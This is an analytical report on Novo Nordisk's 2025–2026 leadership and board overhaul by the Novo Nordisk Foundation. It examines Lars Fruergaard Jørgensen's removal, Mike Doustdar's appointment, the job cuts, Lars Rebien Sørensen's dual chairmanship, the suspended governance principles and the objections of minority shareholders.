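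Sørensen's remarks in October, when he was defending his plan to replace the board, support this reading. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that the directors had perhaps been too slow to see how the US market was changing and to prompt management to adapt the company. He called it a matter of "speed and scope". He was justifying himself after the event, but a dispute over speed and scope would explain how Lund could call the strategy unchanged. The two sides agreed that Novo Nordisk should sell diabetes and obesity drugs, mainly in competition with Lilly, but differed over how quickly and how drastically to reorganise the company for it. Lund conceded to Bloomberg on 16 May that the strategy "must evolve".

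The Foundation gave only commercial reasons. It said in its statement that it aimed to secure the company's growth, and it did not suggest that Jørgensen had neglected patients or research.

### The choice of Mike Doustdar

On 29 July, the company named Maziar Mike Doustdar as its next chief executive. The board chose him unanimously after a search that included internal and external candidates, according to Novo Nordisk's *Maziar Mike Doustdar appointed as president and chief executive officer* (2025). The company did not name the other candidates. It said the Foundation "fully endorses" the choice.

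It is unclear how involved Sørensen was in the selection. Two days later Rønning-Andersson (2025), in *Medier*, relayed Danish media reports that he had taken part. Even without a vote he had influence, because after May the directors were unlikely to pick someone he opposed. Rask and Kraft (2025), in *Eksperter* and a companion article for the newspaper Berlingske, reported that the Foundation had been criticised for a "power play" over Jørgensen's dismissal. A source with knowledge of the search told them the criticism was exaggerated, but someone that close to the process would have had reason to play it down.

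Doustdar was an insider, like all five of his predecessors. Several analysts had pressed Lund in May on whether the company needed an outsider, and he had declined to answer. Doustdar had joined in 1992 and had run the business in Turkey, the Middle East and South-East Asia before taking charge of all sales outside the United States. But the most urgent problem was in the United States, where patients were filling over 100,000 more prescriptions a week for Zepbound than for Wegovy. The company stressed that international sales had more than doubled in a decade under Doustdar, to about DKK 112 billion, but its total sales had almost tripled in eight years under his predecessor.

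There was still a case for Doustdar. He had spent most of his career running sales organisations, while Jørgensen had risen through finance, IT and corporate development, and this difference may be what Sørensen meant by a new profile. Doustdar also knew the company well enough to reorganise it at once. The changes announced with his appointment included merging the two research and development divisions under one head, and the chief scientific officer, Marcus Schindler, retired.

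The company cut its forecasts 34 minutes before it named Doustdar chief executive. BioCentury's *Novo welcomes new CEO with guidance cut and $67B loss in value* (2025) reported the company's loss in market value that day. The timing suited Doustdar, because he started from the lower forecasts when he took over on 7 August, the day after the half-year report.

The cut in forecasts was awkward for Lund, who had told analysts on 16 May, less than eleven weeks earlier, that these still stood and that the board was confident in the plans. One of the company's reasons for the cut was that compounders had ignored the deadline to stop copying Wegovy, which he could not have been sure of in mid-May. But another was competition, which the Foundation had already been worried about.

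### The September job cuts

On 10 September, five weeks after Doustdar took charge, the company announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, or 11.5%. Novo Nordisk (2025) said that rapid expansion had made the organisation complex and expensive, and that it needed to make decisions faster in an obesity market where consumers increasingly chose treatments for themselves. Doustdar also wanted a stronger "performance-based culture".

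About 5,000 of the job cuts were in Denmark. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, put this at around 14% of Novo Nordisk's Danish workforce, which implies a total of some 36,000 employees there. The other 4,000 cuts would then have come from about 43,000 employees abroad, or roughly 9% of them, so the plan cut a larger share of jobs in Denmark than abroad.

The company expected the cuts to save DKK 8 billion a year by the end of 2026, about as much as the restructuring would cost in 2025. It planned to compete with Lilly by spending the savings on developing and selling diabetes and obesity drugs. Because of the cuts, it also had to lower its profit forecast for the third time in 2025.

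| Forecast for 2025, at constant exchange rates | Sales growth | Operating profit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 May | 16–24% | 19–27% |
| 7 May | 13–21% | 16–24% |
| 29 July | 8–14% | 10–16% |
| 10 September | 8–14% | 4–10% |

The last reduction reflected only the one-off costs of the restructuring. Novo Nordisk eventually cut more jobs than planned. Doustdar put the total at 13,000 full-time positions, according to B.T.'s *Langt flere fyret i Novo* (2026).

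By September, Novo Nordisk had a new chief executive whom the Foundation endorsed, a reorganisation was under way, and the Foundation's chair was in the boardroom. Lund and the other directors had accepted these changes, but six weeks later the Foundation moved to replace most of them.

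## How the board was replaced

In the autumn of 2025 Novo Nordisk's board and the Foundation both thought the company needed new directors, but they disagreed about how many and how soon. The board proposed adding a few people with particular skills while preserving continuity. The Foundation wanted a much wider change and did not want to wait for the annual general meeting in March 2026. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that the board was calling an extraordinary general meeting for 14 November.

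Seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders said they would leave: Helge Lund, the chair; Henrik Poulsen, the vice chair; Laurence Debroux; Andreas Fibig; Sylvie Grégoire; Christina Law; and Martin Mackay. The eighth, Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed. So did the four directors elected by employees, whom the Foundation had no power to remove.

Neither side gave numbers when describing its proposal, so it is unclear how far apart they were. They do not seem to have been arguing about the business itself. BioSpace reported that Sørensen told analysts the two sides had not differed on strategy, ambition or execution since Mike Doustdar became chief executive, although Deccan Herald called the dispute a disagreement over strategy. The Foundation supported Doustdar's job cuts but still wanted most of the directors to leave.

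In the summer, the two boards had said they were aligned on the company's future. Sørensen now said they had been aligned only on "the candidates", presumably those for chief executive.

### Why the board called the meeting

Lund said in the company's announcement that the directors had considered the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and concluded that a meeting would be best for the company and its shareholders because it would settle who would govern Novo Nordisk.

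Resisting would have gained the directors less than four weeks. If the Foundation had demanded a meeting itself on 21 October and the directors had used every day the law allowed, the meeting would have taken place by 9 December. Their one-year terms were due to end in March anyway.

But nothing obliged the seven to leave in November. The agenda in Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025) contained only elections, with no motion to dismiss anyone. Kutay did not stand for election because his term ran until March 2026, and his colleagues' terms did too. If the seven had stayed, the Foundation would have had to ask shareholders to remove them mid-term. Because they stepped down, the Foundation got a new board without using its power of dismissal, much as it had brought about Jørgensen's departure in May.

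On the call with analysts, Sørensen instead emphasized that the directors had resigned and called the meeting because the two sides could not agree. "So it was not of our wish," he said, adding that the Foundation would have liked longer to prepare. When an analyst described the events as "a bit of a coup", he said he would rather not use that word.

This is hard to reconcile with the press release from the same day, in which the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) argued for renewing the board as soon as possible because the company's markets were changing so fast. Perhaps the Foundation wanted a quick change but expected more of the sitting directors to stay on while it recruited. Its list of candidates gives some support to this. It had five people ready for November, but one of them was Sørensen and another already sat on the board of Novo Holdings. A sixth, Helena Saxon, would not join until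 March, and the Foundation did not yet have a candidate for a seventh seat. It had clearly started looking for directors before the talks broke down but had not finished.

### The charge of slowness and the board's defence

Sørensen's main complaint was that the directors had been slow to respond to changes in the American market. On a call with journalists he added that they had let the company expand too far even as its growth slowed. "This is a huge failure," he said, according to Hipwell and Parker. He also wanted directors who knew how to sell to consumers, since patients were increasingly choosing and paying for obesity drugs themselves. The company agreed to add direct-to-consumer marketing and expertise in the US drug market to the list of skills its board should have.

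Good evidence supports the complaint about the American market. Novo Nordisk had been losing share there since the second half of 2024 and had been slower than Lilly to sell directly to patients.

At the November meeting, the outgoing board defended its record by pointing out that the company's market value had doubled since 2020. Over the same period, it said, sales had risen by 129%, operating profit by 137% and investment in research and development by 211%, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). Few boards of large companies could match this, and shareholders who had kept their shares since 2020 still had a large gain after a very bad year.

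These figures do not refute Sørensen's complaint, which was about how the board reacted when the Wegovy boom began to fade. A comparison with 2020 includes the whole boom. The research figure could even support his case. Sales had multiplied by about 2.3 and research spending by about 3.1, so research's share of sales had risen by more than a third. The increase may have been a wise investment in the next generation of drugs or part of the overexpansion, and the totals alone cannot show which.

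The board said little in public about why continuity mattered, but its reasons can be inferred. The company already had a new chief executive and a large reorganisation under way. Replacing nearly all the shareholder-elected directors at the same time would leave hardly anyone on the board who had taken part in the decisions the new managers were undoing. The board had also already made the changes the Foundation most wanted, which weakens the argument that it was still too slow in October.

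The scale of the change startled some investors. Lars Hytting of ArthaScope, which held shares in the company, compared it to breaking up with a partner and cutting off all contact at once. He could not recall anything similar in nearly 20 years, especially at a company of this size. The shares fell 2.4% in Copenhagen that day. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets thought investors might welcome the new board as a sign that someone was dealing with the poor results, but said they would wait for evidence of real change.

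### What the Foundation's own representatives knew

Sørensen blamed the board, but two of its members had ties to the Foundation. Kutay ran Novo Holdings and Poulsen was one of its directors. *Board of Directors*, part of Novo Nordisk's 2025 annual report, therefore lists both as not independent, although some news reports counted Poulsen among the independent members who left.

Poulsen and Kutay, the Foundation's representatives on the board, were well informed. The board usually meets seven times a year, but in 2025 it met 18 times before the November election. Poulsen attended every meeting and Kutay missed only one all year. Poulsen and Lund also made up the Chair Committee, which helps the board supervise the executives and reviews their performance. Kutay sat on the committees for board nominations and for research and development. If the directors failed to notice what was happening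 in the United States, Poulsen and Kutay were as well placed as anyone to notice it.

Kutay and Poulsen could have told Sørensen, too. He chaired Novo Holdings, where Kutay was chief executive and Poulsen was a director. Confidentiality may have limited what they passed on, but the most important facts, such as Lilly's growing market share and the results of the CagriSema trials, were public.

The Foundation, with 77% of the votes, could also have replaced the board at the annual general meeting on 27 March 2025, when the directors' one-year terms expired. It kept Lund as chair, although the shares had been falling since the middle of 2024 and CagriSema had disappointed investors twice. Lund told the meeting that Novo Nordisk was still investing to increase its manufacturing capacity. The cost of expansion was visible in the 2024 accounts, where free cash flow after acquisitions was minus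 DKK 14.7 billion, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) AGM 2025 summary* (2025).

Sørensen was still complimentary seven weeks later, when he became an observer in May. He said in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's statement that the board and the executives had "taken actions to address" the recent market challenges. He was about to join them in the boardroom, so he had reason to be tactful. He was polite in October as well, when he thanked the board for its work during years of unprecedented growth on the same day that he spoke of a huge failure. Novo Holdings (2025) published similar thanks to Poulsen for his work on both boards. Such courtesies are weak evidence of what Sørensen thought. The Foundation's votes are better evidence, and it voted for the existing directors until the spring of 2025.

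The board's minutes are not public, so outsiders can't tell what Poulsen and Kutay argued for. They may have pressed for faster action and lost to the six independent directors, in which case it made sense to replace those six. Or they may have agreed with their colleagues until the falling share price changed minds at the Foundation. Sørensen said the two boards had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen, so there was some resistance in the spring. But that doesn't show whether there was any during the years of expansion, when Novo Holdings itself bought Catalent to give Novo Nordisk more factories. The Foundation seems to have recognised the problem somewhat earlier than the board did, but not early enough to make the board look unusually slow.

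Of the Foundation's two representatives, Poulsen left both boards in November, while Kutay, a director of Novo Nordisk since 2017, kept his seat and became chair of its research and development committee. There was a practical case for keeping one experienced director, and the Foundation would naturally choose its own representative. But Kutay had served throughout the expansion that Sørensen was criticising.

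The Novo Nordisk board's annual review of its own work might have helped settle the matter. Each director completes a long questionnaire and talks individually with the chair. In 2025 the directors completed the questionnaire shortly before the November meeting. The company passed the answers to the new chair but drew no conclusions from them, on the grounds that most of the directors were leaving.

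### The election of 14 November

The Foundation and Novo Holdings proposed Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair. De Jong, who is Dutch and trained as a doctor, used to run the Danish ingredients company Chr. Hansen. The other candidates were Britt Meelby Jensen, chief executive of the medical equipment maker Ambu; Stephan Engels, until recently the finance chief of Danske Bank; and Mikael Dolsten, the former chief scientific officer of Pfizer.

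Dolsten, the best-known scientist on the list, dropped out, citing recent personal circumstances unrelated to the company or the Foundation. Novo Nordisk announced this in *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025) at 23:38 Danish time on 13 November, less than 15 hours before the meeting. The deadline for voting by correspondence had passed at nine that morning. The Foundation did not propose a replacement and left the new board to find two more candidates for March, in addition to Saxon.

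The meeting took place entirely online, and Novo Holdings had enough votes to decide every election by itself. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced 81 minutes after the scheduled start that shareholders had elected Sørensen, de Jong, Meelby Jensen and Engels to serve until the annual general meeting on 26 March.

Sørensen told the meeting that he had a clear mandate to support management and prepare the way for his successor. He promised to look after the interests of all shareholders as well as those of the Foundation, and to talk to the minority shareholders about their views.

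Sørensen remained chair of the Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, and now chaired the company's board as well. Lars Green replaced him as chair of Novo Holdings, with Meelby Jensen as vice chair.

The new board still lacked the skills that the Foundation had said were missing. The meeting notice lists neither direct-to-consumer marketing nor expertise in the US drug market among the strengths of the five people who held the shareholder-elected seats after the vote. The notice may understate what they knew, since Meelby Jensen had once been in charge of global marketing at Novo Nordisk and Sørensen had run the company for 16 years. Dolsten would have brought long experience at an American drugmaker. Even so, the early meeting mainly served to remove the old directors and install Sørensen. Most of the new expertise arrived in March, when the Foundation could have elected the same people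 at the ordinary meeting.

### The board before and after

The table sorts the directors by their ties to the Foundation. "Foundation-linked" means that a director also held a position at the Foundation or Novo Holdings.

| | Until 14 November 2025 | After 14 November 2025 | After 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6: Lund, Debroux, Fibig, Grégoire, Law, Mackay | 2: de Jong, Engels | 5: de Jong, Engels, Saxon, van de Winkel, Sequeira |
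| Foundation-linked | 2: Poulsen, Kutay | 3: Sørensen, Meelby Jensen, Kutay | 3: Sørensen, Meelby Jensen, Kutay |
| Employee-elected | 4: Dahl Christensen, Hyveled, Bøjer Jensen, Rantzau | 4: the same people | 4: Dahl Christensen, Bøjer Jensen, Kilic Madsen, Jantzen Asgreen |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 12 |

The number of independent directors fell from six of the eight shareholder-elected members to two of five. The company had aimed for at least half, and would have had three of six if Dolsten had stood for election. Novo Nordisk acknowledged the shortfall in its governance report and said it intended to have at least four independent directors by March.

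Even two was a generous count, because De Jong also chaired Novonesis, the other large company that the Foundation controls. Novo Nordisk classes him as independent, but he owed both positions to the same owner. Engels was the only person elected by shareholders who had no other post in the group.

Foundation-linked directors held three of the nine board seats in November and never had a majority, because the employees kept their four seats throughout. The lack of a majority matters less than it might seem, since every director elected by shareholders owed the seat to the Foundation's votes and knew what had happened to the previous board.

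Shareholders filled the board's empty seats at the annual general meeting on 26 March 2026. All the shareholder-elected seats were up for election, and Novo Nordisk (2026) proposed the five sitting directors and three new ones. Shareholders elected all eight. According to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) AGM 2026 summary*, participants held 57% of the capital and 86% of the votes, so Novo Holdings alone had about nine tenths of the votes at the meeting.

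In October, the Foundation had picked Saxon, a former finance chief of the Swedish investment company Investor AB and a director of the clothing retailer H&M. The new board, with Sørensen leading its nominations committee, found the other two, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. *Novo Nordisk flags board members for re-election amid restructuring efforts* (Kartal Allen, 2026) describes their careers. Van de Winkel, who took over the research and development committee from Kutay, is a co-founder and the chief executive of Genmab, which develops antibody drugs. Sequeira has worked in the drug industry for more than three decades, including at Eli Lilly, and was a division president at the Japanese drugmaker Takeda until the summer of 2025.

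The employees had also elected their representatives to the board. Novo Nordisk's *Election of employee representatives to the Board of Directors* (2026) names two new members, Semsi Kilic Madsen and Désirée Jantzen Asgreen, and two re-elected members, Elisabeth Dahl Christensen and Mette Bøjer Jensen. Liselotte Hyveled did not stand, and neither did Tanja Villumsen, who had replaced Thomas Rantzau. The company's list of committee members describes Jantzen Asgreen as independent. This is apparently a mistake, because the Danish recommendations do not count employee-elected directors as independent.

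By the end of March 2026, only three of the twelve people on the board in October were still there: two employee representatives and Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings. The old board had asked for continuity, but Kutay was the only director elected by shareholders who remained.

### The search for the next chair

Sørensen was 71 when he became chair, and the Foundation said he would serve for only two to three years, which would mean leaving between late 2027 and late 2028. The Foundation asked him to help the new managers restore growth and to find a chair who could lead the company into the 2030s. He told investors in October that the Foundation did not want to be this closely involved for the long term.

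Poul Weihrauch became a possible successor in March 2026, when Novo Nordisk announced that he would attend board meetings as an observer for a year and that it intended to nominate him as a director at the 2027 annual general meeting. Weihrauch is the chief executive of Mars, the American maker of confectionery and pet food, so he has the experience of selling to consumers that Sørensen had said the board needed.

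Sørensen had also started as an observer, and the timing would suit a handover to Weihrauch. If shareholders elect Weihrauch in March 2027, he will have observed the board for a year and served as a director for some months before Sørensen is due to leave. But the company did not describe Weihrauch as the next chair, and Newsquawk's *Novo Nordisk (NOVOB DC) Chairman proposes the nomination of Mars CEO Weihrauch* mentions only a seat as an ordinary member.

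Sørensen will have a large say in who succeeds him. He leads the committee that nominates directors, and he chairs the Foundation, which controls the votes in the election.

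## What could have stopped the Foundation: its own rules, other shareholders and the regulator

When Sørensen became chair of Novo Nordisk while still chairing the Foundation, the Foundation had to suspend three of its own governance principles. Its board had approved the current text of those principles on 6 November 2025, about two weeks after nominating him and eight days before the shareholders' meeting, so it knew then that it was about to make exceptions to them.

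### The governance principles

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles* apply to the Foundation, Novo Holdings, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. They are meant to keep the Foundation at arm's length from the two operating companies and to prevent any one person from having "undue influence" in the group. Three of the eight principles conflicted with Sørensen's new position.

Principle 2 requires Novo Nordisk and Novonesis to have independent chairs. This is meant to assure the other shareholders that the person leading the board has no ties to the Foundation or Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings doesn't need an independent chair because the Foundation is its only shareholder.

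Principle 3 requires the Foundation's chair or vice chair to also be chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings, so that Novo Holdings invests in line with the Foundation's priorities. The Foundation should appoint a second member of its board to the Novo Holdings board.

**Principle 5** allows a person to sit on two boards in the group only if one is directly above the other. The Foundation is at the top, Novo Holdings is in the middle and the operating companies, such as Novo Nordisk, are at the bottom. Someone may therefore sit on the boards of the Foundation and Novo Holdings, or of Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk, but not of the Foundation and Novo Nordisk.

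Until November, Sørensen kept to principle 5, at least formally. He chaired the Foundation and Novo Holdings, which are adjacent levels, and attended Novo Nordisk's board meetings only as an observer. He left the board of Novo Holdings when he became Novo Nordisk's chair. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* explains that this kept him from being chair at all three levels. But his departure also broke principle 3, because neither he nor the Foundation's vice chair, Lars Munch, then had a leading post at Novo Holdings.

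The Foundation's board justified the exceptions in a one-page note, *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*. It found that the need for a chair with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs" the need for an arm's-length relationship. On principle 3, the board thought Lars Green, who sits on the Foundation's board and chairs Novo Holdings, was enough of a link for the time being. Steen Riisgaard had been a second link until he retired.

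This reasoning does not meet the Foundation's own test. The principles allow an exception only if it is "strictly necessary" for the Foundation to be a responsible and capable owner, and one need can outweigh another without making an exception necessary. The Foundation's board would have had to show that an independent chair could not do the job, even with Sørensen as an ordinary director, which was the plan in May. It may have had a good argument, since few independent people know Novo Nordisk well and it would have been hard to find one who could start within weeks. But in its published explanations it only asserted that the company needed his experience.

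The Foundation also missed its own standard for the rest of the board. Principle 1 requires most shareholder-elected directors to be independent, and even the Foundation's original list of candidates would have made only three of the six independent. The current note contains no exception to principle 1, but the board has had an independent majority again since March 2026, so an earlier version may have contained one.

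### Who can end the exceptions

The Foundation's board grants exceptions to the principles and decides when they end, without needing any outsider's agreement. Each exception must be for a limited period, and the board must record it in its minutes and check every year that it is still strictly necessary.

The note sets no end date. It only repeats the intention that Sørensen will serve for two to three years, and it does not define how much of a recovery would be enough for him to leave. The firmest limits on the dual role come from the rules for the Foundation's board. Sørensen, who was born in 1954, must leave that board at 75, and its competency profile limits service to 12 years. He will reach both limits in 2029, after the period he has promised ends.

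The Foundation has rules to keep its chair out of decisions about himself. When its board discusses a member's position or performance, that member leaves the room. Sørensen chairs the committee that nominates members of the Foundation's board, and must also leave its discussions when they concern him. The full board then votes. It elects its chair every spring by a simple majority, and any member can propose another candidate. In 2025 an outside party ran the board's annual evaluation, which the chair and vice chair normally organise.

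These rules would work well enough for a small conflict of interest, such as one over the chair's fees. They are less convincing when the question is whether the chair's main project is failing. Most of the people judging Sørensen need to be re-elected every year, and he leads the committee that nominates them. They can speak more freely while he is out of the room, but he still leads that committee when he returns.

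If Sørensen's colleagues on the Foundation's board lost confidence in him, they would still have the votes to replace him as its chair, and the Foundation could then remove him from Novo Nordisk as well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board*, which includes the employee representatives elected in May 2026, lists four independent members, four elected by employees (up from three), and only two others, Sørensen and Green.

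### The minority shareholders

Principle 2 exists largely to reassure the minority shareholders, so they had the most obvious reason to object when the Foundation suspended it, and several of them did.

- **Norway's sovereign wealth fund** announced four days before the meeting that it would abstain. It was Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder, with 1.79% of the shares at the end of June, and it gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).
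- **CalSTRS**, the pension fund for California's teachers, planned to vote against the changes. Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported this and added that the Norwegian fund's abstention covered all five elections then on the agenda.
- **ISS**, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining. It cited "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk stock falls premarket as investors brace for contentious vote*.
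- **The Danish Shareholders' Association**, which has about 17,000 members, wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Its head, Mikael Bak, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen of Reuters that the Foundation and the company must not be "mixed up".

Counted from the November meeting, Bak's deadline would fall in May 2027. Sørensen's own timetable runs until at least November of that year.

Other investors thought the company's problems were serious enough to justify the arrangement. The German fund manager Union Investment backed the new board. Its portfolio manager Markus Manns listed the company's mistakes in the United States, including launching Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity and underestimating both copies of the drug and patients who pay out of pocket. He agreed that governance was "certainly an issue" but thought shareholders might tolerate it for a while. He was wary of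 what a powerful chair might do and said he did not want "bold actions or risky deals". Novo Nordisk had just lost a bidding war with Pfizer for Metsera, an obesity drug developer.

None of these investors could affect the result. If the Norwegian fund still had 1.79% of the capital in November, it held only about 0.6% of all votes, because B shares carry so few, and about 2.5% of the minority shareholders' votes. Evan Seigerman of BMO Capital Markets said the Foundation's voting power gave it "carte blanche".

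### What the vote count shows

*Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the new board received "over 90% approval", though some important minority shareholders protested or abstained. Most of that approval came from Novo Holdings, and the figure doesn't separate its votes from everyone else's, so minority shareholders' support has to be calculated.

Let *p* be the share of all votes cast that were in favour, and *h* the share of all votes cast that belonged to Novo Holdings, which voted for its own candidates. The minority then cast 1 − *h* of the votes, and *p* − *h* of these were in favour. The approval rate among minority shareholders is:

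(*p* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

*h* depends on turnout. If every shareholder had voted, *h* would have been 77.4%, based on the totals Novo Nordisk published for the meeting. But many small shareholders don't vote. At the annual general meeting in March 2026, participants held about 86% of the votes, which puts *h* at about 90%. The table applies both values to a range of hypothetical results.

| Hypothetical approval among all votes cast | Minority approval if everyone voted | Minority approval at the March 2026 turnout |
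|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 0% |
| 92% | 65% | 20% |
| 95% | 78% | 50% |
| 98% | 91% | 80% |

The "over 90%" figure is therefore consistent with any level of minority support, from almost none to almost complete. At the March turnout, the Foundation's candidates would have needed 95% of all votes to win more than half of the minority votes cast. It is also unclear whether the 90% figure counts abstentions. If it doesn't, an investor who abstained, as ISS advised, would have lowered it less than one who voted against.

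The result also doesn't show why shareholders voted as they did. An investor might have disliked the dual role but still voted for Sørensen because the old directors were leaving anyway and the company needed a board.

The minority had limited influence through persuasion. Sørensen held several meetings with investors after the election, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025*, and in March the number of independent directors rose from two to five. But the Foundation had announced before the protests that it would add directors in March, so the investors deserve little credit for the increase. They won no concession on the dual role beyond the time limit the Foundation had already offered.

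### The Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, a state regulator, supervises enterprise foundations. The act on these foundations, published by Retsinformation, allows the Authority to order a foundation's board to correct a breach of the act or of the foundation's articles. The Novo Group principles are not part of the act or the articles, so the Authority could not order the Foundation to follow them.

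Its past decisions give some idea of what it acts on. In Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Uafhængighed i [Fond 1] og [Fond 2]* (2021), the Authority found that the boards of two foundations were not independent enough, because the same people made up the board of the foundations' only beneficiary. An earlier case, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017), concerned grants, loans and payments connected with a foundation's founder, and its title refers to the removal of board members and to liability for damages. Novo Nordisk's situation was much milder than either, since only one member of the Foundation's board sat on the company's board and nobody had accused him of taking money.

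One provision of the act does address the worry about Sørensen, by barring a foundation's chair from doing work for the foundation beyond the chair's role. The act makes an exception when there is a special need, the board has asked for the work and the work is brief. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2024) applied this rule to a much smaller foundation and explained that it is meant to prevent a harmful concentration of power in the chair, which can weaken control and supervision.

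The rule probably doesn't cover Sørensen's second job. It is about work for the foundation, and he chairs Novo Nordisk for the company, whose shareholders elected him. A critic could argue that he took the job on the Foundation's behalf, to carry out its plan. If the Authority accepted that argument, the exception would be hard to use, because two to three years is not brief. But the Authority has made no known objection.

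The Foundation does approach the regulator when it thinks the law may require it. In June 2024 its lawyers requested approval for an unusual use of its money, in Plesner's *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition* (2024). The Danish government had invited the Foundation to help pay for a project to counter the loss of nature and biodiversity. After press coverage of how the Foundation had reached its decision, it wrote to the regulator again to explain. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Nordisk Fondens beslutninger omkring Den Grønne Trepart* (2024), the government contacted the Foundation in April, and Sørensen informed the rest of the board on 16 May, after the first meetings with government representatives.

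The Authority can be told about an extraordinary step by the Foundation and can sometimes refuse it, but electing new directors at a subsidiary is an ordinary step for an owner, even when it replaces nearly all of them at once. The Authority checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its articles, and has no general power to overrule the foundation's commercial judgement.

The regulator's role may shrink further. Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* describes a draft reform that would leave more of the responsibility for sound management to foundations' boards. For example, Civilstyrelsen, the second state agency, would no longer have to consent to changes in a foundation's articles. The draft would also tighten some rules, including those on agreements between a foundation and its board members, but these target self-dealing and would not have affected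 the events of 2025.

### The two governance codes

Denmark has one governance code for listed companies and another for enterprise foundations. Both are "comply or explain" codes, which means an organisation that departs from a recommendation must publish its reasons, but nobody can force it to comply. The Copenhagen stock exchange's rules apply the company code to Novo Nordisk, and Danish accounting law requires the Foundation to report on the foundation code.

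At the end of 2025 the company reported four departures from its code, two of which resulted from the change of board. Fewer than half of the directors elected by shareholders were independent, and several board committees had too few independent members. The research and development committee had none. The company explained that this was temporary and that it did not want its two independent directors to sit on more than three committees each. It could still write that it "complies" with the code's recommendations, because explaining a departure counts as compliance.

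The foundation code is less strict. It recommends that at least a third of a foundation's board members, not counting employee representatives, be independent, and four of the Foundation's seven were. It also recommends that most of a foundation's board members not be directors or executives of its subsidiaries. The Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* lists three of its ten board members as directors of a subsidiary. The three appear to be two directors of Novo Holdings and the chair of an AI computing company, which would leave out Sørensen, the chair of the Foundation's most important subsidiary. Including him would make it four out of ten, still within the recommendation, and the report does mention his position when it explains why he is not independent.

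Neither organisation reported the dual role as a departure from its code. The codes deal with such roles through the number of independent people on each board, and Novo Nordisk could meet that standard in March without changing its chair. The Foundation's own principle 2 was stricter and ruled out a chair with Sørensen's ties, however many other directors were independent. Principle 5 also barred him from sitting on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. So the only rules that clearly prohibited the arrangement were ones the Foundation had written and could suspend.

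The group also has a seat on the committee responsible for the company code, where Lars Green, the chair of Novo Holdings, is vice chair. There is no sign that he used this position to help Novo Nordisk, and the recommendations that applied in 2025 date from 2020. But investors who want a stricter code would have to persuade a committee whose vice chair is a Foundation insider.

### The employee-elected directors

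The four employee representatives have the same rights and duties as the other directors. The Foundation could not remove them, so in principle they could object more safely than any other director.

The four employee representatives had no say as directors in the November election, but they could influence the board's own decisions. Their influence was greatest just after the change. The board had only nine members between November and March, so they needed one ally to form a majority. They had needed three on the old board of twelve.

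The directors elected by employees also had reason to object, since the company was cutting about 5,000 jobs in Denmark, where those employees work. But there is no public record of these directors opposing the job cuts or the change of board, and the board's choice of Doustdar was unanimous. They may have argued in private, or they may have agreed that the company had to change, since employees have as much to lose from a long decline as shareholders do.

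Employees had a second opportunity to intervene, because their representatives on the Foundation's board could take part in the decision to suspend the governance principles. The Foundation has not published how any of its board members voted.

### The case for and against the dual role

The argument for letting Sørensen chair both the Foundation and the company is that Novo Nordisk had to act quickly. It was losing ground to Lilly every quarter, its chief executive, Doustdar, was new, and Sørensen had run the company for 16 years. As chair of both, he could give Doustdar quick and dependable support for unpopular decisions. Lars Hytting of ArthaScope, who had been startled by the change of board in October, said in November that work the company had neglected for years was "now happening in no time".

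Sørensen also promised that the arrangement would be temporary, saying he wanted to make himself "redundant as quickly as possible" and that the Foundation would return to arm's length once the company had a new chair. In the meantime he had a duty to Novo Nordisk as a whole, and had pledged to serve all of its shareholders. This should not be difficult for most decisions, because the Foundation and the minority shareholders both gain when the company does well. Their interests could differ over dividends, a merger that threatened the Foundation's control, or a deal with another company in the group, such as the Catalent purchase.

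The critics worried mainly about concentrated power, which Thomas Bernt Henriksen, a columnist for Berlingske, called unprecedented. A related objection, that the arrangement damages the Foundation's ability to judge the company, seems stronger. In 2025 the Foundation could assess Helge Lund's record from outside and decide he had been too slow. If Sørensen is too slow, or moves fast in the wrong direction, the Foundation's board will have to find fault with its own chair. Green, as chair of Novo Holdings, is formally responsible for overseeing the company, but he is elected by the Foundation's board, which Sørensen chairs.

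The old directors may have shared this concern. Lund told the November meeting that the two sides had failed to agree on "governance principles" as well as on the board's membership (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*). He did not say which principles. If he meant an independent chair, the dispute was about more than how many directors to replace and how soon.

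The Foundation's articles require it to provide a "stable basis" for the company. In about six months, it brought about the departure of the chief executive and seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders, and it is unclear whether such an abrupt change fits that requirement. Reuters described the episode as a test of a model known for its stability, and Rajesh Kumar of HSBC compared the Foundation to an activist investor.

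The best answer is that the duty concerns the business, not the people who run it. A foundation that left a failing board in place for the sake of calm would be a poor basis for the business. Active ownership was also not a new idea for the group. In *Engaged Ownership in the Novo Group*, an earlier statement of its principles, the Foundation promised to engage with the companies on strategy, finances and governance. It also promised that their boards would have significant independent representation.

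That defence supports the change of directors better than it supports the timing. To justify acting in November, the Foundation would have to show that waiting four months for the ordinary meeting would have done the business real harm.

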